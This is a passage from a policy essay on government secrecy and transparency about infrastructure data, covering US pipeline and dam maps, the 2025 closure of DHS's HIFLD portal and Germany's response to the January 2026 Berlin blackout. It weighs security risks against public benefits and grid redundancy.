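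Disclosure let people ask questions that only insiders could have asked before. In a statement from the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats, Representative Bart Stupak asked why the NRC had not sought a fine for the spill. The event reports that the NRC later released also included two emergency notifications, the most serious kind, from the Virginia factory.

Representative John Dingell, the committee's chairman, welcomed the new policy as the one the NRC used for all its other licensees, but those licensees were also covered by a blanket secrecy rule. In July 2014 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that monitors nuclear safety, learned that the NRC had for nearly a decade withheld every document that nuclear plant owners sent it about fire protection and emergency planning. The group and four others asked for a change that November. *NRC Restores Public Access to Information*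 (Lochbaum, 2015) recounts that the agency had restored access by September 2015. The NRC thus kept blanket secrecy for power reactors for several years after it had ended the practice at two factories following a scandal.

There doesn't appear to be any public report of a theft or an attack that made use of the released files.

### The pipeline map and the San Bruno explosion

The National Pipeline Mapping System is a federal map of the large pipelines that carry natural gas and hazardous liquids over long distances. It leaves out the small pipes that supply gas to homes. By mid-September 2001, it covered 87 percent of the hazardous-liquid lines under federal jurisdiction, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US national mapping system growing, adjusting to security concerns* (2001).

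A public website for the map opened in 2001 and closed to the public after the September attacks. The pipeline regulator reviewed the data with other federal agencies and then gave access only to government agencies and pipeline operators until April 2007, according to *U.S. DOT Provides Secure Access to the Nation's Pipeline Data with GIS* (Ashby, 2008). The security case for restricting the map was stronger than for most other withdrawals of 2001, because two of the four datasets that RAND found both useful to an attacker and hard to replace concerned pipelines.

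The public version that opened in 2007 is an example of coarsening. It shows one county per session and gives each pipeline's operator, the operator's contact details and the product carried. Users can zoom in until an inch on the map represents 2,000 feet, which shows a resident that a pipeline runs nearby but not which side of the street it is on. The designers left out some layers, such as drinking-water areas. Users can print the map but not download the data. The federal catalog's entry for PHMSA's *National Pipeline Mapping System* still lists these terms. Officials can apply for a fuller version covering their own jurisdiction.

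On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) ruptured in a residential area of San Bruno, California. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. Dennis Haag, the city's fire chief, testified to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that his department had not known the pipeline was there. It knew of two others along the freeways, and a worker servicing a line had happened to mention one of them in the 1980s. ABC7 News reported that the residents Haag spoke to after the fire "had no idea they were on a pipeline".

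The investigation doesn't support blaming this on the secrecy that followed September 11. A PG&E manager told the NTSB (2011) that the national map would have shown the pipeline. Local agencies were eligible for access even while that map was closed to the public, and anyone had been able to view the county version for more than three years before the explosion. Haag's department had never consulted either map. When investigators asked why, Haag said the department had not determined that there was a "need to know".

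Haag also said that knowing about the pipeline wouldn't have changed how he fought the fire, but would have let his department plan and train for such an accident, according to Insurance Journal's *Local California Fire Chief Unaware of Gas Line Before Explosion* (2011). The final report, NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), attributed the rupture to a badly welded section of pipe installed in 1956 and to the company's failure to find it. PG&E then took 95 minutes to stop the gas, partly because the pipeline had no automatic or remote shutoff valves. The board called the city's emergency response "prompt and appropriate". It did not list restricted information as a cause or as a reason the accident was so severe.

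The case is more useful as evidence of what publication achieves. PG&E had sent 15,000 customers postcards asking whether they knew of transmission pipelines in their community. Twenty people replied, and half of them said they did. Carl Weimer, who ran the Pipeline Safety Trust, a watchdog group set up after a fatal pipeline fire in Washington State, told the hearing that readers of the company's brochure had to get through pages about how safe and reliable gas was before they reached the safety advice. PG&E also held an annual meeting for fire departments, where it displayed a large map. Fewer than 20 people usually came, although one of Haag's officers attended in 2010.

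Gating depends even more on people knowing to ask. A researcher who needs grid data knows the grid exists, but a fire chief who thinks the gas pipes in his city serve only its houses has no reason to apply for a map of larger pipelines. The NTSB had found a similar lack of awareness among emergency responders after a 2007 pipeline accident in Carmichael, Mississippi. After San Bruno, it recommended that regulators require operators to give local emergency agencies each pipeline's diameter, pressure, contents and potential impact radius, without waiting for a request. This is more than the public map shows, and operators can send it to those agencies without publishing it. According to the fact sheet *National Pipeline Mapping System* from PHMSA, the pipeline regulator, more than 4,000 emergency responders have access to the mapping data. The country has tens of thousands of fire departments.

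No public report seems to link the reopened map to an attack on a pipeline.

### Dams and the towns below them

The government started collecting national data on dams because dams had failed. After the Buffalo Creek flood of 1972, Congress told the US Army Corps of Engineers to inventory and inspect non-federal dams. President Carter ordered inspections of the most hazardous ones after the Kelly Barnes Dam failed in 1977, as FEMA's *National Dam Safety Biennial Report 2016 2017* (2020) recounts. These efforts produced the National Inventory of Dams, which now lists more than 90,000.

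The inventory rates each dam's hazard potential, which is the harm a failure would do. A "high" rating means that a failure would probably kill people. The rating doesn't depend on the dam's condition, so even a sound dam is rated high if it sits above a town. Inspectors rate condition separately, and residents need both ratings to judge their risk.

The Army Corps of Engineers released data in 2002 but then began refusing requests for dam inspection data, citing the USA PATRIOT Act and national security, according to IRE's guide for reporters, *Finding the story Dams* (2018). It later let people with a login search its dam inventory online. But on the advice of the National Dam Safety Review Board in 2007, it removed each dam's hazard rating and nearest city.

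The security case resembles the one for restricting the chemical industry's off-site consequence analyses. A national list of dams whose failure would kill people could help an attacker choose targets, though more crudely, because it doesn't include how many people would die. Residents could also have used the two missing fields to learn that they lived below a dangerous dam.

An association of investigative reporters still had 1993 to 2002 copies of the dam inventory, which it sold to news organizations for a small fee. Because dams stand for decades, an old copy was nearly as useful as a current one for choosing a target, but much less useful for checking whether regulators were keeping up as towns grew and dams aged. The Center for Public Integrity complained in 2010 that the public could not find out which downstream areas the government had classified as high-hazard in 2008 or 2009.

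In 2005, Maryland refused to give a journalist the names of 19 potentially hazardous dams from its own report, citing terrorism. The Society of Environmental Journalists points out that other public sources identified the state's high-hazard dams, and that Maryland's next dam emergency, in 2006, followed heavy rain.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers also restricted inundation maps, which show the land that would flood if a dam or levee failed. *Interim USACE Policy on Release of Inundation Maps* (2008) required staff to mark every copy "for official use only". Emergency managers and other federal agencies could see the maps only after signing a non-disclosure agreement. The maps would help an attacker estimate the damage from a breach, but they would also show residents which way to evacuate.

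The Corps reopened these records gradually. It dropped the login requirement in 2015. The 2018 inventory let anyone see hazard ratings and download some of the data, but only approved government users could see condition ratings, according to Wai Halana's *National Inventory of Dams Available to the Public* (2019). An October 2020 Corps policy allowed the public to see inundation maps, and the Corps added them to the website in 2021.

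In its announcement, reposted by DredgeWire as *USACE Publishes Policy Update for Inundation Maps* (2021), the Corps said that the maps would help people understand the risk from its dams and make better decisions during a flood. Journalists had pressed for the data for years, and Davis (2022), in *Key National Dam Database Gets Major Upgrade*, points to a 2019 Associated Press investigation of dams. Their work may well have influenced the decision, but the Corps did not cite a news investigation or a dam failure as the reason.

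The inventory is still in the federal government's public data catalog. Its coverage is uneven because the first inundation maps on the website were only for the Corps's own dams, about 740 or less than 1 percent of the total. State and federal agencies may also restrict information about dams they regulate, so a resident's access can depend on who is responsible for the dam upstream.

### Reopening as a natural experiment

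Restoring public access to records is closer to an experiment than withdrawing them, because withdrawals usually coincide with other new security measures. When access is restored, the dam or pipeline stays the same, the information becomes public on a known date, and no emergency forces other changes that week. If secrecy had been preventing attacks, they should become more common afterward.

None of these reopenings seems to have led to a reported attack, which is more reassuring the longer the records have been open. The last column of the table gives the highest attack rate that would still leave at least a 5 percent chance of seeing no attacks, assuming attacks occur independently.

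| Record | Public again since | Years to December 2026 | Highest rate consistent with no attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline map, coarsened | April 2007 | 19.7 | One every 6.6 years |
| Fuel factory documents, redacted | About May 2008 | 18.6 | One every 6.2 years |
| Dam hazard ratings | About March 2019 | 7.7 | One every 2.6 years |
| Corps inundation maps | Late 2021 | 5 | One every 1.7 years |

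The absence of attacks is good evidence that reopening the pipeline map does not bring an attack every year or two. It is little help in judging whether reopening adds one attack every 50 years, which could still be a serious harm if the attack were on a large dam. Even these limited conclusions assume that the public would hear about every attack and learn what the attackers had read. The attack on Colonial Pipeline came after the map reopened, but it was a computer intrusion and should not be counted as a harm of reopening the map.

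The comparison with the years when the data were restricted is no stronger as evidence. Davis notes that terrorists attacked no US dams in those years, but if they have attacked none since, the comparison can't show whether secrecy worked. Old copies and other sources also remained available during the restriction, so reopening the records changed less for an attacker than it would have after a full closure.

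Agencies also reopened only the parts they considered safest, often after removing details. The quiet since 2007 is therefore evidence about releasing a county map with limited zoom, and it doesn't justify publishing a reactor's risk model. It is also weak evidence about AI, because all four reopenings came before AI agents that could search and combine public records. For most of the years in the table, people had to do that work by hand.

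Reopening records reveals more about the benefits of access than about the harms, because people who use public records often say so. At Erwin, hearing requests rose from none to six. In Kansas City, the Corps's dam safety staff use the inventory and its inundation maps in exercises with local emergency managers, according to the U.S. Army's *Full transparency*. An agency could learn more about the harms if, before reopening a record, it wrote down what it expected to go wrong and how soon, and then published the result. It would rarely detect a small rise in attacks, but it would at least learn whether its security staff had predicted a large one.

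## The closure of the federal infrastructure map portal in 2025

The government gradually reopened its pipeline and dam maps, but in August 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) closed Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data (HIFLD), a collection of map layers that had been public for nine and a half years. Each layer shows one kind of place, such as hospitals, cell towers or power plants, and users can combine layers to see, for instance, which nursing homes are in a flood zone.

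### From discs to a public portal

After September 11, federal, state and local agencies discovered that their maps disagreed. In early exercises, two agencies placed the same power plant a mile apart, according to *The Rise, Power, and Uncertain Future of America's Open Infrastructure Data*, a history from Project Geospatial, an online publication about digital mapping. Officials and contractors began assembling a single shared version, often with little funding. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which also commissioned RAND's audit, sponsored the work from 2002. According to NGA (2022), the collection had more than 455 layers by the time the agency handed it to DHS.

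For roughly the collection's first 15 years, the government sent it on discs only to approved agencies, which had to treat it as "for official use only". This account comes from *DHS HIFLD Open*, an article by Esri, whose software ran the later portal. In February 2016, DHS put about 275 layers, half of what it had, on a public website called HIFLD Open.

AFCEA's *DHS Opens GIS-based Datasets, Facilitates Collaboration* reports how David Alexander, the department's geospatial information officer, explained the change at the launch. He said the first response to the attacks had been to protect infrastructure from terrorists, but the department now also had to think about economic security and resilience. It wanted businesses and ordinary citizens to be able to plan for emergencies too. Alexander said the decision balanced opening some data against keeping other data secure, so DHS had already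 considered the security implications of the layers on the public site.

Local responders welcomed the site. Eric Fisher of the fire department in Fairfax County, Virginia, told the NAPSG Foundation (2016), a group that promotes digital mapping in the emergency services, that the site would add regional data to the county's own. CISA, the part of DHS responsible for protecting infrastructure, was still recommending the site to community planners in October 2022, in *Mapping Your Infrastructure* (2022).

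The open tier eventually grew to more than 400 layers, according to the portal's front page, DHS's *Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data*. The secure tier held sensitive layers and data that the government had licensed from companies. Access requires either a government identity card or a federal login account, plus an approved data use agreement and a federal sponsor.

### The notice and the reason

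DHS announced on June 24, 2025, that it would close the open tier by September 30. On August 5 it moved the closure up to August 26, which gave users the three weeks it had promised them to download what they needed. Layers that existed only on the open tier would move to the secure tier. For the rest, DHS would tell users which agencies' websites to try.

DHS gave no reason for the closure in its notice, which the NAPSG Foundation's *News & Notes* (2025) reproduced. Project Geospatial reports that DHS said hosting the site was no longer a priority for its mission. Project Geospatial's follow-up article, *The Phoenix Project*, mentions a second justification, that most of the data were available elsewhere. Neither reported explanation mentions security or AI.

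The way DHS closed the site also makes an unstated security motive unlikely. DHS announced the removal two months ahead and invited everyone to take a copy, which it would probably not have done if it thought the maps were dangerous. Under the notice, whether a layer moved to the secure tier depended on whether another website hosted it, not on how sensitive it was. The layers that moved covered schools and public venues as well as energy and communications.

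Project Geospatial calls the closure hypocritical because, that same month, the DHS inspector general praised the department for meeting a legal requirement to make its map data easy to share with people outside the federal government. The charge is a little harsh, since other agencies still published most of the layers. But DHS replaced the portal with a spreadsheet of links, and anyone who wanted a national map had to rebuild it from those links.

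The closure shows what happens when a government withdraws infrastructure data that the public already has. DHS didn't claim there was a threat, so the closure can't be used to judge whether DHS was right about one.

### Copies and a successor

In 2001, the government could order 335 libraries to destroy their copies of a disc about water supplies because the copies were still federal property. When it closed the map portal in 2025, it had no comparable way to recall files that anyone could have downloaded since 2016.

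Volunteers saved a complete set of the portal's map layers. In *Federal GIS Data Saved and Archived*, Donnelly, the head of mapping services at Brown University's library, describes how two people copied the layers over the summer, one writing the software and the other checking for gaps. In the fall, twenty volunteers catalogued the files and deposited them in a public archive, with help from Donnelly's students. They saved 415 layers in all, and another person, working alone, had copied more than 300 in two days.

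Most of the agencies that produced the data kept publishing it, so the Federation of American Scientists' *In Remembrance of Dearly Departed Federal Datasets* lists the portal as a discontinued tool rather than a terminated dataset. The public lost a convenient way to reach the data, as well as official access to the layers that were not publicly available elsewhere.

In 2026, a coalition called Public Environmental Data Partners and a firm called Fulton Ring opened a successor portal with more than 400 layers from the archive. They plan to check and update the layers with help from the librarians who saved them, according to the coalition's *HIFLD Next*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Federal Data Help Communities Prepare for, Respond to, and Recover from Hurricanes* credits the new portal with restoring basic information for disaster responders who come from elsewhere.

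Keeping the layers current will be harder than saving them was. Donnelly expects the archived copy to be useful for a couple of years and then to become mainly a historical record. Public Environmental Data Partners' *Beyond Preservation* adds that the value of the original lay largely in its shared definitions, without which users have to guess whether two similar-looking datasets measure the same thing. For example, if one state counts all licensed hospital beds and its neighbor counts only staffed ones, an official who adds the two counts together before a hurricane will overestimate the room for patients. DHS's review of new and updated layers was meant to catch such problems.

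Volunteers can write definitions and review data as well as DHS did, but they can't make their map the official one. During Hurricane Irma in 2017, DHS set up a site as the "single authoritative source" of map data for the thousands of people involved in the response. Rescuers from different agencies need to agree in advance which map to follow if two disagree during a flood, and a volunteer portal might not settle that even if it were more accurate than the federal one.

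The public's loss is easy to exaggerate, because the federal portal was patchy. According to its successors, some layers, including the one for hospitals, were out of date before the closure. The railroad bridges layer that DHS was recommending in 2022 dated from 2009, and the department warned users to check any data before relying on them for safety.

An old copy of the data is good enough for some purposes. *A Comparative Multi-Hazard Risk Assessment of the US High-Voltage Transmission Network* (2026), a study of natural hazards such as cyclones and lightning, used a 2023 version of the portal's power line layer. Power lines, like dams, rarely move, so a three-year-old map works well for both a national study and an attacker.

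### Who needs the updates

Emergency managers depend much more on fresh data. In a webinar after the closure, Caroline DeMay, who manages mapping for the city of New Orleans, said the city had used the portal's layers as part of its base map and to check its own records for mistakes. The layers included hospitals, dialysis centers, group homes, schools, ports and supply depots. In her slides, part of NAPSG Foundation's *Navigating the HIFLD Transition*, DeMay stresses that the city's surroundings keep changing because of the busy port, frequent floods and large events such as Mardi Gras.

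New Orleans also sits between two parishes, Louisiana's equivalent of counties, that have major refineries and industrial sites. The city has better information about its own buildings than any federal database, but it lacks comparable information about its neighbors' buildings. A national collection gave it data on both in the same format.

According to Oregon's testimony, the state's emergency management department used the portal in its disaster map viewer and to identify areas at risk, relying mainly on the communications and energy layers. After the announcement, its mapping coordinator, Daniel Stoelb, used DHS's spreadsheet to go through the collection layer by layer. The staff checked whether each dataset covered anything in Oregon, where it would now be hosted, and whether a state agency had better data. They copied the layers disappearing from public view, including some moving to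 the secure tier, so that their partners would at least have a snapshot.

If such a review takes 15 minutes per layer, one state needs about 104 hours to get through 415 layers. Fifty states working separately would need almost 5,200 hours, or two and a half years of one person's working time, to replace the closed federal portal. An attacker interested in one kind of facility in one area can skip nearly all of this work.

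According to Stoelb, the review turned up state and local data that were sometimes more valuable than the national layers, and it brought the department closer to its partners. "HIFLD is still here, just in a different way," the presentation concluded. Officials with access to the secure tier still have a central collection, and DHS asked users, through the NAPSG Foundation, to explain which layers they needed so that it could decide what to renew and update. Bill Dollins, a contractor who worked on the collection in its early days, considered the open tier only a "nice to have" for the department's core mission.

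That is probably right for a state emergency department, but less so for a charity that runs shelters, a university that studies floods or a reporter comparing counties, because none of them can easily find a federal sponsor. DHS had opened the collection in 2016 for these users.

An attacker loses much less than any of them because he needs only one correct entry, which he can check by going there or looking at a commercial online map. An emergency manager needs the whole list to be right, since one missing nursing home may mean that nobody sends a bus there. Suppose a county has 40 facilities of some kind and each has a 3 percent chance of closing or moving in any year. The 3 percent is an assumption, and the example leaves out new facilities, which would make the list even less accurate.

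| Years since the last update | Chance that a given entry is still right | Chance that all 40 are still right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 30% |
| 2 | 94% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 3% |
| 5 | 86% | 0.2% |

After three years, the manager's list almost certainly contains an error, but someone who picks one entry at random will still be right nine times out of ten. It would take almost 23 years for half the entries to go out of date. So even if every agency had stopped publishing on the day the portal closed, the harm to the manager's planning would have begun within a year, but the protection would have taken decades.

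The agencies in fact kept publishing data, so a manager can usually find newer data by searching for it. Denice Ross of the Federation of American Scientists warned in the same webinar that this may not last. Ross expected the layers to be "more brittle" without DHS at the center, at a time when federal agencies were losing staff and contracts. No central office is now responsible for noticing if an agency stops updating a layer.

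An AI agent could now do much of what Oregon's staff did by hand, for either a manager or an attacker. But it can't find an update that nobody has made, or decide which of two conflicting maps the fire departments of three counties will follow. These limits hinder the manager more than the attacker, who mostly doesn't need the update or an agreed map.

Withdrawing published data makes more sense when the data lose their value quickly. If an agency had been posting a chemical store's daily inventory or a list of faults awaiting repair, old copies would soon be of little use to an attacker, so stopping new releases would protect the site quickly. The portal's layers mostly showed the locations of large, fixed and visible structures, which remain useful for choosing targets for decades. How long the data stay useful also matters for other withdrawals, including the Pentagon's removal of weapons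 test reports that outsiders had already archived. Before withdrawing public data, officials should consider how long old copies will help an attacker and how soon the lack of new ones will affect everyone else.

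## The Berlin blackout of January 2026 and Germany's turn against transparency

DHS closed its map portal without claiming that anyone had misused it. German politicians began calling for less infrastructure data to be public after an attack, while some of its victims still had no electricity.

At about six in the morning on January 3, 2026, arsonists set fire to a bridge carrying high-voltage cables in southwest Berlin. About 45,000 households (more than 100,000 people) and 2,200 businesses lost power in snow and frost. *Resilienz in Berlin*, the June 2026 report of a mayor-appointed expert commission (Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues), calls it Berlin's worst blackout since the Second World War. Engineers rerouted other lines to supply two hospitals by that evening and restored full supply on January 7. The commission recorded no injuries.

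### What is known about the choice of target

A far-left group calling itself a "Vulkangruppe" (volcano group) claimed the attack. Several groups have used that name since 2011 to claim arson attacks on power, rail and telecommunications lines, and one of them publicly condemned the January attack. The federal prosecutor opened a case against unknown suspects. The Bundesregierung (federal government) wrote in *Anschlag auf die Stromversorgung in Berlin* (2026), a reply to Green members of parliament, that initial suspicion fell on a Vulkangruppe but that investigators were also considering other culprits.

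The members had asked how professional the choice of target was. The government refused to answer this or to describe how the attackers carried out the arson, because the details could obstruct the investigation. There is therefore no public finding on how the attackers chose the bridge or whether they used published data. They may have studied a map, walked past the bridge or known someone who worked on the grid.

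Rasha Nasr, who handled the infrastructure bill for the Social Democrats, said in a statement from the party's parliamentary group that published details could make attacks like the one in Berlin easier. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that they did so in this case. The Green members asked whether someone might have used parliamentary questions to gather information about the grid. The government replied only that all such questions are in a public database.

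### The demand for less disclosure

Berlin's energy senator, Franziska Giffey, called for better protection of sensitive data on January 5, two days before power was fully restored. Holger Lösch of the industry federation BDI said that security-relevant details must not be publicly accessible, according to Berlinboxx's *Forderungen nach mehr Schutz der Infrastruktur* (2026). The energy and water association BDEW complained that grid operators had to present their infrastructure to everyone on a "silver platter". The USGS spokesman had used the same phrase to defend the recall of the water-supply disc in 2001.

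On January 28 the coalition committee, where the leaders of Germany's governing parties settle their differences, took up the demand. Its resolution, *Schutz Kritischer Infrastrukturen durch angemessene Transparenzregeln* (2026), calls for a "paradigm shift" from extensive transparency to prioritizing resilience. The parties wanted federal and state authorities to review public geographic data on critical infrastructure and restrict them where public safety required it. They also promised to start work immediately on a law to reverse the default for selected infrastructure, so that operators who now have to publish data unless an exception applies would keep them closed unless an exception required publication. Britain's energy regulator, by contrast, makes network companies justify each restriction.

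The resolution had no legal force, and it did not specify which infrastructure the parties would select or which data they considered sensitive. It also promised better physical protection, faster repairs and emergency supplies, so the coalition did not regard secrecy as sufficient on its own.

Artificial intelligence played almost no part in this debate. The resolution's section on transparency doesn't mention it. BDEW came closest to an AI argument four months before the attack, when it warned that outsiders could combine detailed network data with locations and past power flows to draw conclusions about individual installations. It named data mining as one danger, but this mosaic argument does not depend on AI. AI came up more directly when members of parliament asked whether a machine had written or translated the letter claiming responsibility. The Berlin commission used AI to research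 its report and check it for contradictions.

### What parliament passed

The day after the coalition's resolution, the Bundestag (the lower house of parliament) passed the KRITIS-Dachgesetz, an umbrella law on critical infrastructure. The government had approved the draft the previous September. The law implements a European directive whose October 2024 deadline Germany had missed, as the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) pointed out. The law requires operators to assess their risks, draw up plans for coping with failures and report serious incidents.

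Parliament's interior committee added a sentence on transparency to the bill. Under the version the Bundestag (2026) adopted, the government is to write a national resilience strategy that includes "considerations" on transparency duties for critical infrastructure. The added sentence does not close any register or repeal any duty to publish. In a separate resolution, the governing parties asked the government to review those duties and change them where necessary. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, let the law pass on March 6 despite reservations (Stemmler, 2026, *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*).

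That month, the federal government was still examining proposals to abolish or weaken particular publication duties, according to another reply to the Greens, the Bundesregierung's *Stärkung der kritischen Energieinfrastruktur* (2026). The Greens had asked for the exact laws and paragraphs under review, but the government named none.

Berlin raised the matter at the conference of German energy ministers in the spring. In June its expert commission urged the city to keep pressing for sensitive infrastructure data to be removed from the public internet. The commission did not define "sensitive" or give evidence that such data had helped the arsonists. The utility EWE was also still asking for restrictions that month. Its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, *Einschränkung von Veröffentlichungspflichten für KRITIS Netzdaten zur Stärkung der Resilienz* (2026), covers data on networks,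 capacity and location. The broad change industry wanted had therefore probably not become law by mid-June. It isn't clear whether the promised legislation followed in the second half of the year.

### Registers, plans and European law

In *Veröffentlichung von Daten zu kritischer Infrastruktur (KRITIS) im Energie- und Telekommunikationssektor* (2026), the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) examined which infrastructure records Germany could close to the public. Several of them already had protections in February, and one was not public.

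| Record | Contents | Who could see it | Existing limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market master data register | Basic data on power and gas installations, such as their size and capacity | Anyone | Operators can keep data on critical installations out if they prove a special need for protection |
| SMARD, the electricity market platform | Market data, including power generation | Anyone | The regulator needs the transmission operators' consent to publish data that could endanger supply |
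| Telecommunications infrastructure atlas | Cable ducts, fiber lines, masts and similar structures | Registered staff of local authorities, network operators and their contractors | Owners need not supply data on certain critical parts |
| Planning files for major power lines and gas pipelines | Drawings and an explanatory report | The public, for one month | Authorities cannot drop public participation |

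An operator worried about a critical power plant could therefore already ask the regulator to keep the plant's data out of the master register. If operators rarely use that exception, or if the regulator demands too much proof, the government could fix the procedure without closing the register to everyone.

Germany was also preparing to publish more. The energy law, as it stood in February, required the regulator to open a new national transparency platform by December 29, 2026, with current data on the production, transport, trade and consumption of energy. BDEW's warning about combined data concerned this platform, and BDEW objected above all to real-time values, every quarter of an hour, for each point where networks connect. The regulator has discretion over which additional data to collect, and it could meet much of the objection by publishing regional totals, or by publishing detailed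 values after a delay. Researchers and consumers could still follow the energy market. Local gas companies already publish a map that shows the areas they supply but not the pipes.

European law limits how far Germany can reduce transparency requirements on its own. EU regulations apply directly, so Germany can't repeal the duties they impose on electricity and gas operators, though the electricity regulation lets operators withhold certain details about critical installations. Directives leave more room, and those on energy often require only the information a functioning market needs. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste concluded that Germany could probably require less disclosure from some operators than it does now.

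Rules on geographic and environmental data are harder to avoid. The 2007 INSPIRE directive requires governments to share many kinds of geographic data online, and a 2003 directive lets anyone request environmental information from public authorities. Both allow exceptions for public security, but officials must interpret these narrowly and consider the public interest in each case. A German law that withheld an entire category of such data without looking at individual cases would probably conflict with them.

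The planning files are a special case because residents need them to protect their rights. When a company wants to build a high-voltage line, residents can inspect the plans for a month and then have two weeks to object. They can't object to a route they haven't seen, and going to court later may be too late. The research service concluded that restricting participation would defeat the purpose of the procedure, and the EU's rules on environmental assessment also require participation. Germany couldn't simply order volunteers to take down their own maps of pylons and power lines either, because the constitution protects the people who collect and publish such information.

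### The spare cables on the same bridge

Engineers design power networks to survive some failures, and this protection does not depend on secrecy. Under the N-1 principle, a network of N components must keep working after the loss of any one of them. For example, a district that needs 100 megawatts might have three cables that can carry 60 each. If one cable fails, the other two can carry 120, which is enough for the whole district. If two fail, the third can carry only 60, and part of the district loses power.

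The German government told parliament that the Berlin network had met the N-1 principle because there were parallel cables on the bridge. It gave the same answer about an attack in September 2025, when arson at two pylons elsewhere in Berlin cut off about 50,000 customers for up to 35 hours. In both cases the spare line ran beside the line it was meant to back up, so a single fire could disable both.

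Suppose two cables can each supply a district alone, and each is out of service one day in a thousand. If their faults are independent, both will be out one day in a million. Now suppose they share a bridge, a fire destroys both once every 50 years, and repairs take five days. The district will then be without power about one day in 3,650, roughly 270 times as often as if the faults were independent. Adding a third cable to the same bridge would hardly help, because the fire would destroy it too.

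Separating the cables would force an attacker to reach two places to cause the same blackout. Engineers call this geographic redundancy. Berlin's grid operator had finished half of its work on separating cables when the January fire happened, according to Broemme and colleagues. The federal government was considering whether to extend the N-1 principle to cover location, and grid companies expected to finish a paper in 2026 on revising the principle.

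Ordinary reliability figures do not reflect this kind of risk. The average Berlin household was without power for 8.6 minutes in 2024, less than the national average of 11.7. The January blackout affected about 3 percent of the city's people. If they went without power for two days on average, the blackout added about 86 minutes to the city's average per household, ten times the total for 2024.

Redundancy also includes backup power inside buildings. The commission found that about 95 percent of Berlin's solar installations supplied no power during the blackout because they could not run without the grid. Gas and district heating still reached almost all the buildings, but many heating systems lacked the electricity for ignition or the 20 to 30 watts needed to run a pump. A small backup supply could have kept many of those homes warm. The commission wants essential services to be able to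 run for 72 hours without outside power, and for ten days by 2029.

Such measures work whether or not an attacker has a map, and they also help after a storm or a digging accident. But separate cable routes cost a lot and take years to build, whereas an agency can take down a web page in an afternoon. This is the best practical argument for secrecy, provided that the page contains something an attacker needs and the agency doesn't treat removing it as a substitute for those measures.

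The new law may also miss some of the places that most need protection. *Bedingt resilient* (Rudischhauser, Fella and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the government's security policy academy, notes that many of the law's duties were to apply only to operators serving more than 500,000 people, about five times the number who lost power in January. The states can designate smaller installations, so protection may depend on where people live. The researchers regard public data as an aggravating factor but put more weight on the shortage of spare capacity. They also think Germans often confuse resilience with invulnerability, when it means keeping systems working through a disruption and recovering quickly.

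### Visible cables and hidden dependencies

AG KRITIS, an independent group of infrastructure experts, opposed the turn toward secrecy from the start. Its members said that anyone who pays attention while walking through a city can find power routes and phone masts without an online plan. They wanted operators to build spare capacity first, so that damage would not immediately cause an outage.

They are right about a cable bridge by RAND's test of uniqueness, because removing it from a map won't hide it from people who pass it every day. Their argument is weaker for most of the network, because 99 percent of Berlin's 35,800 kilometers of power lines are underground. An accurate map of those lines may be hard to replace, although buried cables are also harder to reach. Limiting access to such a map is better than withdrawing it, as with Britain's underground register, and Germany already limits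 access to its telecommunications atlas.

A passerby also can't see how many homes depend on a particular cable or whether its backup runs beside it. These details, like the population figures in American chemical accident plans, help an attacker choose the most damaging target, and few members of the public need them for a whole city. The industry has a much better case for protecting them than for hiding the location of pylons, but a general rule against publishing "infrastructure data" would treat both the same way.

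Berlin's administrative court took a different view of uniqueness when it considered a request for infrastructure data under the freedom of information law. It rejected the argument that private collections had already made the data available, reasoning that official data are more reliable and may therefore still deserve protection. This makes sense for details an attacker can't check, such as the capacity of a buried cable, but much less sense for a visible structure, since an attacker can confirm a volunteer's map by going there.

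Germany could test some of these claims better than most countries, because attacks there are fairly common. Police recorded 121 politically motivated offenses against energy facilities in 2022, 173 in 2023, 151 in 2024 and a provisional 146 in 2025. With about 150 cases a year, chance alone would rarely produce a year-to-year fall of a quarter. But the total rose by 43 percent between 2022 and 2023, so other factors clearly affect it, and a fall after a restriction would not prove that the restriction worked. The police figures also aren't broken down by type of facility, which would let researchers compare facilities whose data had been restricted with those whose data remained public. Prosecutors could also publish what convicted attackers had read, once doing so no longer endangered a case.

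### Hiding a weakness until someone repairs it

Keeping a weak point secret can protect it while engineers fix it, but secrecy also removes a reason to hurry. Suppose a hidden weak point has a 1 percent chance of being attacked each year and its owner, under no public pressure, takes ten years to fix it. The chance of an attack before the repair is almost 10 percent. If publication doubled the yearly risk but shortened the repair to three years, the chance would be about 6 percent. If publication quadrupled the yearly risk and the repair still took three years, the chance would be more than 11 percent, and secrecy would be the better choice. These figures are invented, but in general secrecy helps only if it reduces the yearly risk by a larger factor than it lengthens the repair.

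Nobody has published enough about the Berlin bridge to say which case it was. The operator was already separating the cables, so it didn't need the public to point out the problem. If residents had known how much depended on the bridge, they might have pressed for faster work or bought camping stoves in case of an outage, but an arsonist with the same knowledge might have attacked sooner.

A regulator can put some pressure on companies to fix weak points without making those weak points public. The German government said that nobody had reported the bridge to it as a weak point before the attack. Transmission companies must analyze their networks for weak points every two years, but local distribution companies must do so only on request. Germany could make the analysis routine for both, set a confidential deadline for fixing each serious problem, and publish how many repairs were late. Once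 a repair was complete, the company could disclose what had been wrong and how long the repair took.

This works only if someone outside the company and the ministry can see the confidential part. When the Greens asked how federal institutions would keep working through a long blackout, the federal government refused to answer, even in classified form, arguing that any risk of a leak was unacceptable. It is reasonable to keep details of backup systems from the public, but if no member of parliament may see them, parliament can't find out whether the backups are adequate until the next blackout.

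The Berlin commission wants the city to build a "digital twin", a computer model of Berlin's supply systems that would show how a failure in one spreads to the others. The model could reveal shared weak points like the cable bridge before anyone attacks them. But it would also gather the dependencies most useful to an attacker in one place, so the case for strictly limiting access is much stronger for the model than for the public registers.

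## The Pentagon's removal of weapons test reports because of AI, 2026

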